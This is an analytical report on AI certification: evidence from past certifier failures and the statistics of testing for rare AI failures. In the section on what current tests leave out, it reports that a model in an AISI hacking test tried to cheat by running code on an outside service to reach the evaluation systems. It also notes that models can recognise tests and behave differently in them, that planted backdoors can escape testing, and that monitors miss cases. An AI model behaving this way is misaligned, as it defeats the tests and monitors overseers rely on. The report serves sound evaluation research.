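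Randomising the buyers would be better. Suppose a government has certified a set of AI tools for local councils and releases the results to a random half of the councils now and the rest after 18 months. Both groups can buy the same tools at the same price. If the share of councils using any of these tools rises from 20% to 32% in the early group and to 28% in the later group, the certificates raised adoption by four percentage points. The researchers would have to keep the results from leaking to the later group and stop suppliers from advertising them there. To include the effect of certification's cost on adoption, they would also need some markets where suppliers didn't have to pay for it.

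A simple comparison would need about 2,000 buyers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a four-point effect, and England has only a few hundred councils. Schools or small businesses would provide larger samples. Monthly records from before the release would also help, because they would let researchers compare each buyer's behavior before and after it.

The study would also need logs showing how many staff used each tool, for which tasks, and whether they still used it a year later. To measure harm as well as use, it should record serious errors and complaints from people outside the organisation.

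The British government has set aside £11 million for new methods of AI assurance and says it may use some of the money to test them at its AI Adoption Hubs. If more hubs want a pilot than the fund can support at once, a study could assign the starting dates by lottery at almost no cost. A study using suppliers' usage records and the dates on existing ISO/IEC 42001 certificates could begin sooner, but it would be weaker because the suppliers chose when to apply.

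## Certificates that misreport quality

Even if a randomised study showed that certificates increase the use of AI, the extra use might be of bad systems. Participants in the label experiments followed whatever grade a product had, and buyers can have good reason to rely on a fairly careless certifier. The benefit of more use depends on how closely certificates match quality. Researchers can check this only where someone has measured quality independently of the certifier, which is rare.

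### Websites that wanted a privacy seal

In the late 1990s American websites began to display seals from organisations that vouched for the sites' handling of personal data. The best-known seal came from TRUSTe, which charged sites up to $7,999 a year. In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman (2009) compared popular websites with and without the TRUSTe seal. He used data from SiteAdvisor, whose software gave each site a new email address to measure the junk mail that followed, and installed the site's downloads on a virtual computer to check for spyware.

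Of the 924 sites with a TRUSTe seal, 50 (5.4%) failed SiteAdvisor's tests, compared with 2.5% of roughly 528,000 sites without the seal. A visitor who knew these figures should have trusted a site slightly less if it had the seal.

Edelman blames adverse selection, meaning that the least trustworthy sites were the most eager to get certified. A site that plans to misuse its visitors' data gains a lot from looking respectable, and TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants said about themselves. TRUSTe (2006) replied that 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every successful one had to change something first. Both claims are compatible with Edelman's result. By his figures, untrustworthy sites were about 2.2 times as likely as trustworthy ones to hold the seal. TRUSTe could have rejected half the untrustworthy applicants and none of the trustworthy ones and still produced that ratio,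 if untrustworthy sites were about 4.5 times as likely to apply.

Edelman didn't observe which sites applied for seals, so he had to infer that bad sites were eager to apply. Sites with seals also tended to be more complicated, which gave them more ways to fail. When he compared only sites with sign-up forms or downloads, the gap between sites with and without seals shrank but remained statistically significant.

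A more serious problem is that TRUSTe's rules neither limited how many emails a site could send nor banned intrusive advertising software, so some of the 50 sites may have met the standard. If so, the seal was accurate about privacy policies, and visitors were wrong to read it as a general mark of safety, much as people in the Swiss survey did with the Digital Trust Label. Edelman also discloses that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

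But TRUSTe's enforcement record supports his view. In its first ten years it reportedly revoked two seals. None of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003 led it to require a change or visit a site. In 2014 it settled charges by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, that it had skipped more than 1,000 yearly reviews while telling the public it did them.

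BBBOnLine, a rival seal, did better than TRUSTe. It required applicants to belong to their local Better Business Bureau, a business association that handles customer complaints, and to have a satisfactory record there. It also examined each applicant in more detail. Only three of its 287 sites (1%) failed SiteAdvisor's tests. About seven would have failed at the rate for uncertified sites, so the difference could be chance, but BBBOnLine's seal was still a better sign of quality than TRUSTe's. BBBOnLine charged nearly as much as TRUSTe and had the same kind of customer, so thorough checking seems to have mattered more here than who paid.

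### Auditors who depend on the firms they audit

Letting firms pay their own auditors can do great damage, however, when nobody checks the auditors' work. The best evidence comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, which since 1996 has required plants with a high potential to pollute to hire a private auditor. The auditor visits three times a year, measures emissions and reports to the state regulator.

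The rules were strict on paper. The regulator could strike off an auditor for a false report, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while proper measurements at a textile plant, the most common kind in the area, cost around 40,000 rupees. At that price, many auditors can't have taken all the readings they reported.

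For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to change the audit system for two years at a randomly chosen half, approximately, of 473 plants. They assigned each of these plants an auditor by lottery, so the plant could not pick a lenient one or dismiss a strict one. They paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges visited unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the half of auditors whose readings best matched these re-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the worst quarter earned 35,000.

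Late in the second year, the colleges also re-checked a sample of plants under the old system. For soot and dust from boiler chimneys, auditors had reported 93% of these plants within the legal limit, but the re-checks found 59% of the plants above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, compared with 19% of the re-checks. An auditor can make up a figure slightly below the limit at no expense, and it attracts little attention.

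The table covers all the pollutants and follows from Duflo and colleagues' estimates.

| Share of readings | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Within the limit, according to auditors | 84% | 67% |
| Within the limit, according to re-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Readings over the limit that auditors passed | about 65% | about 14% |

The last row corresponds to the false-pass rate in the economic examples, where society was worse off if bad systems harmed outsiders and the rate was above about 44%. Gujarat's old audits were well above that threshold, though it depends on the example's invented numbers.

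Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at plants under the reformed system. The improvement therefore didn't come from attracting more honest auditors.

Plants in the reformed system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their emissions were on average 0.21 standard deviations lower than those of the other plants, and the dirtiest plants had made the largest cuts. Those plants had the most to fear from an accurate report because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. In the year before the study, it had cut off water or electricity to about one plant in ten. Accurate certificates would do less to improve AI systems if neither buyers nor regulators acted on them.

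The researchers made all the changes at once, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depend on one another. For example, re-checks alone would be weak because an auditor with a reputation for leniency would still win customers. The reform also didn't end false reporting. Auditors still reported 39% of their soot and dust readings as just under the limit, while only 14% of the re-checks fell in that range.

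This remains the clearest case of a certification system that began to report quality accurately and also improved it. A second inspector could measure the same chimney with the same instruments a few days later, an advantage that AI certifiers often won't have.

### Shopping for a rating

Plants in Gujarat's old system could quietly shop for a lenient auditor. Before the 2008 financial crisis, shopping for credit ratings was ordinary business practice. A credit rating is a graded opinion of how likely a borrower or security is to repay. Banks that bundled home loans into securities paid agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's to rate those securities. A bank could ask several agencies for a preliminary opinion, then pay for and publish only the most favourable.

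Shopping for ratings inflates them even if every agency is honest. Suppose three agencies each rate a security, and each is equally likely to be one grade too high, exactly right or one grade too low. The best of the three ratings will be two-thirds of a grade too high on average. If the security is harder to judge, so that the agencies' errors are two grades instead of one, the best rating will be 1.33 grades too high on average. Shopping therefore distorts ratings most for complicated new products, on which honest experts disagree. Mortgage securities were such products, and so are most AI systems.

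Investors could correct for shopping if they knew how many agencies the bank had approached, but the bank had no reason to tell them.

Agencies also had a motive to please their customers. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies of whether this affected ratings. Griffin and Tang (2011) compared two teams within a single agency, one that worked on new ratings and was close to the business side, and one that monitored securities already rated. The monitoring team judged complex debt securities more accurately, and the gap between the teams predicted later downgrades, so the agency evidently had the expertise to do better. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by the companies and one paid by investors. The ratings differed more where the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake. Differences in the agencies' methods don't easily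 explain why the gap would grow with the money involved.

The official US inquiry into the financial crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities to which Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 later lost it. Ratings shopping and conflicts of interest explain only part of this, because the agencies' models also underestimated how far house prices could fall across the country at once.

### Which inspector turns up

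A certificate can also vary for reasons unrelated to the seller. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Hugill, Short and Toffel, 2021) describes a study of nearly 17,000 audits at almost 6,000 suppliers worldwide. The auditors checked whether suppliers followed multinational companies' codes of conduct for working conditions.

Audit teams reported fewer violations if they had visited the same supplier before, if they had less training or experience, or if all their members were men. They also reported fewer when the supplier, rather than the buyer, paid for the audit.

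Nobody re-checked these factories as the colleges did in Gujarat, so some of the differences may be real differences between factories. A supplier that volunteers to pay for an audit may have less to hide, and audit firms may send novices to the easier sites. But these explanations are unlikely to account for the whole pattern, especially since the effect of payment matches the one found in Gujarat.

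Such differences can lead a buyer to rank a worse factory above a better one. If factories pass when inspectors find fewer than ten violations, a factory with 12 would fail if an experienced team found 11 of them but pass if a new team found only eight. A better factory with ten violations would fail if the experienced team found them all. The results of AI tests probably depend even more on who carries them out, because red-teaming takes ingenuity and has no complete checklist.

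### TÜV Rheinland and the PIP implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold silicone breast implants around the world for almost two decades. Its notified body was TÜV Rheinland, a large German certifier, whose certificate allowed PIP to sell the implants throughout the European Union. PIP had approval to use medical-grade silicone from a named supplier, but it filled many implants with cheap industrial silicone. By the time investigators uncovered the fraud in 2010 and the company closed, hundreds of thousands of women had received its implants.

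TÜV Rheinland didn't test the gel in finished implants. It has always maintained that its job was to inspect the manufacturing process, according to Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015). PIP knew when the inspectors were coming and could hide what it was doing. But its purchase records showed that it had bought far too little approved gel for the number of implants it sold. If a company sells 100,000 implants that each need 300 grams of gel, it needs about 30 tonnes. If its invoices showed only ten tonnes, inspectors would have reason to suspect that it was using another gel, even without cutting open an implant.

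French courts took years to decide whether TÜV Rheinland should have asked that question. A lower court held the certifier liable in 2013 and ordered it to pay millions of euros to patients and distributors. An appeals court reversed that decision in 2015, so hundreds of women had to repay their compensation.

In 2017, in a related German case, the European Court of Justice ruled that a notified body has no general duty to examine devices or a manufacturer's business records. But if it sees evidence that a device may not comply, it must take all the steps needed to find out. France's highest court applied this test in October 2018 and threw out the 2015 decision. According to Jones Day's *French Supreme Court Clarifies Surveillance Obligations of Notified Bodies* (2019), the court reasoned that TÜV Rheinland's subcontractor had stated that it checked PIP's raw-material records, and so should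 have investigated further.

The case then went back to the appeals courts. In February 2021, one of them ordered TÜV Rheinland to pay €3,000 each to more than 13,000 women, or roughly €40 million, as DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) reports. Three months later, a court in Paris also found negligence, but TÜV Rheinland's *Decision of the Paris Court of Appeal* (2021) stresses that the court dismissed many of the claims. The dispute was before France's highest court again in May 2023, 13 years after PIP closed.

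In the criminal case, the same court had recognised TÜV Rheinland as a victim of PIP's fraud. The civil and criminal findings are consistent, because a certifier can be both deceived and careless. CMS's *French PIP/TÜV decision* warns notified bodies that a manufacturer's fraud won't necessarily protect them if a thorough inspection would have discovered it.

The threat of liability came too late to protect these patients, and the decade of reversals made it a weak incentive for other certifiers. The 2018 reasoning may also encourage cautious certifiers to promise less, because TÜV Rheinland got into difficulty partly because its subcontractor said it had looked at the records. An AI certifier could likewise limit its certificate to documents and disclaim any view of the system itself.

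### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the 737 MAX, but Boeing employees did much of the certification work. The FAA doesn't have enough staff to check every part of a new airliner, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to confirm on its behalf that the design meets the rules. Boeing still pays these employees and decides whether to promote them. Under ISO and IEC definitions, their checks are first-party, although passengers see only the FAA's approval.

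The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled. Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was pitched too steeply into the oncoming air. MCAS was originally designed to act only in rare high-speed manoeuvres and could move the horizontal part of the tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. After test flights in 2016, Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time and could activate repeatedly.

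Boeing's extension of MCAS made a sensor failure much more dangerous, but the certification process didn't account for the change. The FAA officials responsible for pilot training didn't know about the extension when they agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. In a 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived those officials.

A faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia in October 2018, and all 189 people on board died. That December the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after a similar failure, killing 157 people.

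The two disasters had different causes. TÜV Rheinland was independent of PIP but examined too little. The Boeing employees who acted for the FAA could examine the aircraft closely, but they worked for the company whose schedule depended on their findings, and vital information didn't reach the officials who needed it. Delegation has an advantage, because outsiders may take months to learn what a manufacturer's engineers already know. AI developers similarly know more about their systems than any certifier does.

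### Compliance reports produced in bulk

A current case concerns SOC 2 reports, which large companies require from their software suppliers and which cover how a supplier handles data. Suppliers increasingly use automated tools to gather evidence for the auditor. Some vendors of these tools also sell the audit as part of a package, set its price or send the auditor most of its clients. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* (2026) warns that such arrangements can compromise an auditor's independence, and lists a "100% pass rate" among the promises auditors may not make.

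The American Institute of CPAs, which created SOC 2, has since told the accountants who review other firms' work to look for reports that are too similar. According to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026), one risk is that a firm issues reports with identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests for different clients, which doesn't meet professional standards. Reviewers can't detect this from a single report, so those who see warning signs should typically compare about five.

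In 2026 an anonymous former client accused Delve, an American start-up that uses AI to prepare compliance reports, of faking reports and relying on auditors who approved them without proper checks. *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026), in MIT's student newspaper The Tech, reports that the founders deny this and call the accusations a smear campaign based on fabricated claims. The accusations are therefore weak evidence about Delve. The institute's guidance, which doesn't mention Delve, is much better evidence that auditors have been using too little judgement in some SOC 2 reports.

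Delve's co-founder told Inc. in January that the company had more than 1,000 customers in over 50 countries (*The Delve Scandal*, 2026). Delve promised certification in days where others took weeks or months, which appeals to a supplier that needs a report to win a contract. If the buyer checks only that a report exists, a careful three-month audit has no commercial advantage over a quick one.

### What buyers did afterwards

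Buyers did not desert TRUSTe, a certifier that misled them. The number of sites with its seal rose from 1,467 in January 2000 to 1,554 in January 2006, while the share that Edelman classed as untrustworthy rose from 1.8% to 3.4%. These figures include seal holders outside his main comparison and rely on a site's behaviour in 2006 as a guide to its earlier behaviour. Sites were still paying for the seal in 2006, and they could easily have tested whether it brought in customers by showing it to some visitors and hiding it from others.

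Edelman suggests that many visitors were slow to learn, so the good reputation of TRUSTe's first members helped later, worse ones. Competition also favoured the seal that was easier to get. BBBOnLine, whose seal was stricter, issued only 631 certificates and then closed to new applicants.

After credit ratings misreported the quality of American mortgage securities, investors lost trust in the whole class of securities, but the loss of trust largely spared the agencies that had rated them. Almost no new mortgage securities were issued without government backing in 2008, so sound securities of this kind became nearly as hard to sell as bad ones. This resembles Akerlof's market for lemons, although falling house prices and a general shortage of credit also kept investors away. The large rating agencies survived, and investors went on using their ratings for company and government bonds.

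Regulators reacted more visibly to the PIP scandal than patients did. *EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies* (Mezher, 2017) notes that the case heavily influenced the revision of Europe's rules for medical devices. PIP's fraud has therefore also harmed honest manufacturers of unrelated products, who now face long waits for certificates. TÜV Rheinland remains one of the world's largest certifiers.

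The 737 MAX damaged the FAA's standing most among other aviation authorities, which had usually followed its lead on American aircraft. China grounded the MAX two days before the United States did, and Europe one day before. When the FAA cleared it to fly again in November 2020, European regulators waited for the results of their own review. Airlines cancelled more than 600 orders in 2020, when the pandemic had also reduced air travel, but then began ordering again in large numbers. They had little choice because Airbus, the only other large supplier of comparable aircraft, had a waiting list of several years.

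It is too early to judge the effect on SOC 2. AAFCPAs' *SOC Compliance Tools Under Scrutiny* (2026) says confidence in such reports has fallen, but AAFCPAs is an accounting firm with an interest in promoting more thorough audits. *Journal of Accountancy* says demand is still growing. Buyers who distrust a quick report will probably ask for one from a better-known auditor, which would favour suppliers that can afford it.

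None of these histories has a comparison group, so they can't show how much trust any failure destroyed. They do suggest that buyers react more to a visible disaster than to a bad certificate. Two crashes within five months left no doubt about which aircraft had failed. But a person who received 400 junk emails couldn't easily trace them to a website with a privacy seal, and a job applicant can't easily tell that a certified hiring system rejected her by mistake. If most harm from AI is this hard to trace, a certifier could misreport quality for years without losing customers.

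## What a safety certificate for advanced AI would have to measure

An honest and thorough certifier can still issue misleading certificates if its tests measure the wrong thing. A safety certificate tracks risk if certified systems cause less harm than comparable uncertified ones and if higher grades predict lower harm. Harm to people other than the buyer has to count, because a hiring system can satisfy the employer who bought it while wrongly rejecting applicants.

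A certificate can meet this definition without making any system safer. If only careful developers apply, certified systems will cause less harm than others even if the certifier changes nothing about them, so buyers can still rely on the certificate. To show that certification itself reduces harm, researchers would need a randomised comparison like the one in Gujarat.

### Checking certificates against incidents

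Edelman could check TRUSTe's privacy seal because SiteAdvisor had tested the same websites independently. For AI, the closest equivalent would be a record of incidents in use. Raw counts would mislead, because widely used systems have more chances to fail and some settings are more dangerous than others. In the hypothetical figures below, certified systems have half the incident rate of uncertified ones in both settings but do worse overall, because hospitals use them more.

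| Setting | Certified systems | Uncertified systems |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 80 incidents in 8 million uses (10 per million) | 40 in 2 million (20 per million) |
| Offices | 2 in 2 million (1 per million) | 16 in 8 million (2 per million) |
| Total | 82 in 10 million (8.2 per million) | 56 in 10 million (5.6 per million) |

The difference in hospitals is too large to plausibly be due to chance. The difference in offices could easily be chance, since there were two incidents and four would be expected at the uncertified rate.

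Uneven reporting can hide a real difference in incident rates. Suppose certified systems cause half as many incidents per use as other systems, but certified suppliers must report incidents and disclose 80% of them, while other suppliers disclose 40%. Both groups would then report the same number of incidents per use.

Few of the necessary records exist. Papakonstantinou and colleagues point out that the United States has no standard, mandatory channel for reporting AI failures, whereas aviation has mandatory incident reporting and regulators collect reports of drugs' side effects. The AI Incident Database relies on voluntary reports, and its coverage is too limited to fill the gap. A proper test would also need usage figures from suppliers, broken down by setting and system version.

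Researchers can't use incident records to check whether a certificate predicts disasters that have never happened. They could check whether its grades predict smaller failures and near misses, but they would then have to assume that systems with fewer of these are also less likely to fail catastrophically. That assumption may be wrong, because a model that rarely makes mistakes with customers' invoices could still be very useful to someone planning a cyberattack.

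### What current tests leave out

Until such records exist, certifiers have to rely mainly on tests, and some tests don't measure the hazard that people use them to rule out. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) examined eight widely used test suites that developers cite as evidence that a model is fit for release. Two of them, XSTest and SafetyBench, don't measure how often a model helps someone do harm. XSTest includes 250 safe requests and measures how often a model wrongly refuses them, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions.

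Kaur also compared two collections of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real messages to chatbots. The test prompts resembled one another at least three times as closely as they resembled the real messages, so the collections don't represent ordinary use. They may still represent attacks fairly well, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

A model may also get a good score by cheating. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a test of hacking ability that was accidentally set up to be impossible to solve. The model tried to cheat by running code on an outside service to reach AISI's evaluation systems. AISI's monitor for cheating can miss cases, so the number it detects is a minimum.

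A more basic problem is that most tests examine a model, while the harm depends on the whole system around it. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, proposes evaluating the "configured system", which includes the model's instructions, tools, permissions and safeguards. For harm that begins with a technical failure, the expected loss per use is

P(failure) × P(harm, given a failure) × average severity of the harm.

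If a customer-service agent wrongly approves a refund once in every 1,000 requests, at an average cost of 200, the expected loss is 0.20 per request. A separate program that blocks 95% of the wrong refunds would cut that loss to 0.01. A test of the model alone would give the same result with or without that program. It would also miss harm that involves no failure, such as when a system does exactly what a fraudster asks.

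*On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) suggests that an AI component needs no safety rating of its own if a simpler, properly certified system checks every dangerous decision and can block it. This would work for enforcing a refund limit or a robot's maximum speed. It would be much harder to apply to medical advice from a chatbot, because no simple program can recognise all bad advice.

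Test results can also stop being true when conditions change. Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, prove this with two models that differ only in how they respond to one signal, which never appears in the certifier's data. The models score the same on accuracy and on how well their confidence matches their results, but one starts making mistakes once the signal appears in real use. No test that relies only on the model's answers to the certifier's data can distinguish the two.

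The proof shows that such a pair can exist, not that many real models have this flaw. But a deliberately planted backdoor works this way. To find one before it activates, a certifier may have to examine the model's internals, and outside testers often don't get that much access.

Testers may also fail to draw out everything a model can do, so if they find no dangerous ability, the model may lack it or their methods may have been poor. Kaur recommends a positive control, which means trying the same methods on a model known to have the ability. Suppose a testing campaign would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the campaign fails, the odds that the model is acceptable rise ninefold. If it would also have succeeded against 85% of acceptable models, its failure raises those odds by only half. Kaur says developers often build suitable reference models but almost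 never report how well their tests work on them.

Models can also recognise some tests and behave differently in them. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a UK AI Security Institute report, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find that many of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening.

### Three million clean trials

Even a perfect test has trouble with rare failures. If a system fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%:

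(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

Under the statistical rule of three, a certifier needs about three million trials without a failure to show that a failure rate is below one in a million.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 |
| 1 in 1 million | about 3 million |

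Showing with 95% confidence that a model fails on fewer than one in a million harmful prompts takes about 3 million tests if it never fails, and about 4.7 million if it fails once. AdvBench, a popular set of 520 harmful prompts, can show at best that the failure rate is below 0.57%, at the same confidence level. A model that failed on one prompt in 1,000 would still have a 59% chance of a perfect score.

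A computer can run three million short trials, but a person judging the answers at one minute each would need 50,000 hours, or more than 25 years of full-time work. An automated judge is much faster but makes mistakes. If it misses half of all harmful answers, finding no failures in n trials supports an upper bound of only 6/n on the failure rate, so the certifier needs six million trials to support a bound of one in a million. Even that rate may be too high, since a system used 100 million times a day would fail about 100 times daily.

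The number of trials required also depends on the statistical method. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes a certification framework for AI regulation that uses Hoeffding's inequality, a more general bound that is very conservative for rare events. In its standard form, ruling out a failure rate of 1% takes about 15,000 trials without a failure, compared with 299 under the rule of three. The paper acknowledges that such a conservative bound could deny certificates to systems that are safe enough.

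A system can also pass by luck, whichever method the certifier uses. At 95% confidence, a system whose failure rate is exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing. Ten independent attempts raise the chance of passing at least once to 40%, so the certifier has to count every attempt.

Makers of self-driving cars face the same problem. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, concluded that test-driving alone can't provide enough evidence of safety, because the cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports one of their results, that the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their rate is no higher than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

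These calculations treat the test as the only evidence. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a contributor to a system safety mailing list objects that nobody would build a self-driving car without extensive precautions, and argues that the better question is how much test driving adds to what engineers already know. This is a fair point about cars, whose brakes and steering engineers understand well, but it applies less to advanced AI because developers understand much less about why a large model behaves as it does.

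### Why real use is not a series of independent trials

The rule of three assumes that trials are independent and resemble real use. Test prompts often aren't independent, because evaluators write a limited number of templates and generate many variations of each. A model that handles one variation will probably handle the others. A standard correction divides the number of prompts by

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

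where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ measures how similar the results are within a template. If ρ is 0.1, three million prompts from 3,000 templates provide roughly as much information as 30,000 independent ones. They could rule out a failure rate of one in 10,000, not one in a million. Kaur warns that this correction is approximate, but repetition always makes a clean result less informative.

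In real use, failures also come in groups, as when a news event or a change in the law makes thousands of answers wrong at once.

Adversaries are harder to test for because they don't choose inputs at random. Suppose one prompt in a million gets past a model's safeguards. Half a million random tests would probably miss it. But an attacker who finds it can use it repeatedly and publish it, and everyone who copies it will succeed too. The average failure rate across random prompts is therefore almost useless as a measure of the danger.

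A certificate would also have to account for how many attempts an AI agent can make and whether it keeps its progress after a failure. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, modelled tests of dangerous multi-stage tasks, such as an agent setting up its own computing infrastructure. In one example, testers start the agent at each of four stages ten times, and it fails every time. They want to be 97.5% confident that it has at most a 1% chance of completing the whole task. The results support that claim for up to 169 tries at individual stages if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but for only ten if it keeps its progress.

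Some researchers try to predict rare failures instead of waiting to observe them. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports an experiment with 25 paraphrases of each of 309 queries. The researchers estimated how likely a harmful answer was for 30% of the paraphrases, and used the pattern to predict the worst risks among the rest. The predictions were reliable, but the paraphrases were split at random. Versions of the same query probably ended up in both groups, which made the task easier than predicting what new users will ask. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) similarly assumes that past queries resemble future ones. That assumption could hold for a customer-service system with steady traffic, but an attacker will look for a query unlike any in the records.

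### Narrower claims and continued checks

A certifier can avoid some of these problems by limiting its claim to a specified use. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) uses the example of software that recognises stop signs on public streets in Germany. A bound on the failure rate from testing holds only if the test images represent those streets and nobody uses the software elsewhere. Suppose a system fails 0.1% of the time within its certified use and 20% of the time outside it. If 5% of its use is outside, the overall failure rate is about 1.1%, or 11 times the certified figure. Technical limits on where the system runs would therefore protect users better than a warning in the manual.

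An assessment can also fail because its scope is too narrow. The Center for Democracy and Technology notes that New York City's 2021 law requiring audits of AI hiring tools appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. A certifier has to choose a scope small enough to test but large enough to include the main ways the system could hurt people.

Expiry dates and rules for retesting account for changes to a system after it has been tested. Srivastava's method records the exact configuration tested for each piece of evidence, along with an expiry date and the components the evidence depends on. If a developer gives a customer-service agent a new payment tool, the tests of its spending limits lapse, but the tests of its speech recognition may still be valid. Repeating only the lapsed tests should cost less than repeating the whole assessment after every update. Srivastava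 acknowledges that nobody has yet validated the method. A developer could also overlook a dependency, since a change to the underlying model might affect everything.

Grades are more useful if they correspond to a level of risk, as the safety integrity levels do in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems. According to *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, a level 1 system may fail at most one in ten times it is needed, and a level 4 system at most one in 10,000. By the rule of three, showing this by testing alone would take about 30 trials without a failure for level 1 and 30,000 for level 4. Buyers can at least check such a grade against later failures.

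The grade should also state its uncertainty. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which sets out a protocol for testing AI evaluation methods, reports no false positives among 20 components, with an upper limit of 13.9% on the true false-positive rate. The protocol labels this result "safety confirmed" because the researchers had set a tolerance of 20% in advance. A buyer who saw only the label would probably be surprised that the true rate could be nearly one in seven.

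Grades can also record progress that a pass/fail test would miss. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, testers could get past the safeguards of every AI system they examined, but the time they needed to find a general method for doing so rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. Both generations would fail a test that demanded unbreakable safeguards. The extra hours probably deter casual misuse, but a determined group can put in the time, and no one has shown how much harm the delay prevents.

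Monitoring after release can provide the large samples that testing can't. A popular service may handle three million requests a day. If it monitors them all and would notice any failure, it could collect enough evidence within a day to bound the failure rate at one in a million. A certifier could therefore start with a provisional certificate for a small number of users and widen it as evidence accumulates. But the users would bear the risk during the trial, so this approach suits a tool that summarises meetings much better than one that controls a power station.

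The weak point is the assumption that monitors detect failures. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) explains that many techniques for monitoring AI are new and that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood. People outside the supplier's company also need a way to report harm, because the supplier's logs may not show it.

The certifier must also be able to withdraw a certificate. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) shows that a certificate nobody can revoke does not limit the harm from an attacker who waits until after certification. It also shows that monitoring with revocation reduces this harm, but fewer tasks get done. Buyers have to learn of a withdrawal quickly, for example through a public register that their software checks automatically. If a certifier almost never withdraws a certificate, as TRUSTe almost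 never withdrew its seal, suppliers have little reason to fear a bad result.

### The Carnegie Mellon prototype

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, sets out one of the more complete processes for outside assessment of AI systems. It examines both how an organisation built a system and what the system does. The process is a prototype and doesn't yet lead to certificates, but it shows what an assessor might look at.

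The assessor first identifies people in six roles, from the organisation's leaders to the system's users and the communities it affects. Interviews then cover the system's whole life, beginning with whether AI was a sensible answer to the problem and ending with how the organisation monitors the system. The assessor also collects data, code, models and documents. For each topic, the process and the outcome are each rated lagging, basic, intermediate or industry-leading.

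The final report gives the entire system one of four grades:

1. The assessor did not have enough access to evaluate it.
2. The system falls short of baseline expectations.
3. It meets the baseline but lacks evidence of best practice.
4. It meets best practice and the most advanced industry standards.

The first grade is useful because it prevents a developer from passing when evidence is lacking. The other grades describe compliance with good practice rather than how often a system causes harm. Kim and colleagues also intended the topics to carry equal weight, although failing to test a system before deployment could matter far more than a gap in its paperwork.

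The researchers tried the process on two systems. One sorted business documents at a large private firm, which had abandoned it before deploying it, and the researchers interviewed four people there. The other, still in testing, was a tool to help a public agency allocate housing assistance, and they interviewed seven people. They also asked six experts in assurance, auditing or governance for their opinions.

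The interviews revealed problems that a test of the model would have missed. Someone who worked on the document system described "building something that no one was asking for", and an early assessment might have saved the firm the cost of building it. A user of the housing tool had no way to find out how it affected people.

The pilots couldn't show whether the grades match the systems' actual risk. The researchers collected no data on outcomes, such as the models' measured performance, so they tested only part of their method. They didn't interview anyone from the communities the systems affected. They also revised the method after the first pilot, and members of the same team carried out both pilots. Some of the experts worried that different assessors would reach different judgements, and one thought the consequences of an error could be "quite severe". A simple next step would be for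 two teams to grade the same system without seeing each other's results.

Kim and colleagues call their evidence exploratory. They say a true test of effectiveness would be a randomised study that followed organisations over time to see whether their systems improved. Such a study would also have to record harm at each grade to establish that the grades track risk. One expert found the method less applicable to general-purpose models, so it may suit a housing tool better.

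### Whether pass/fail certificates are premature

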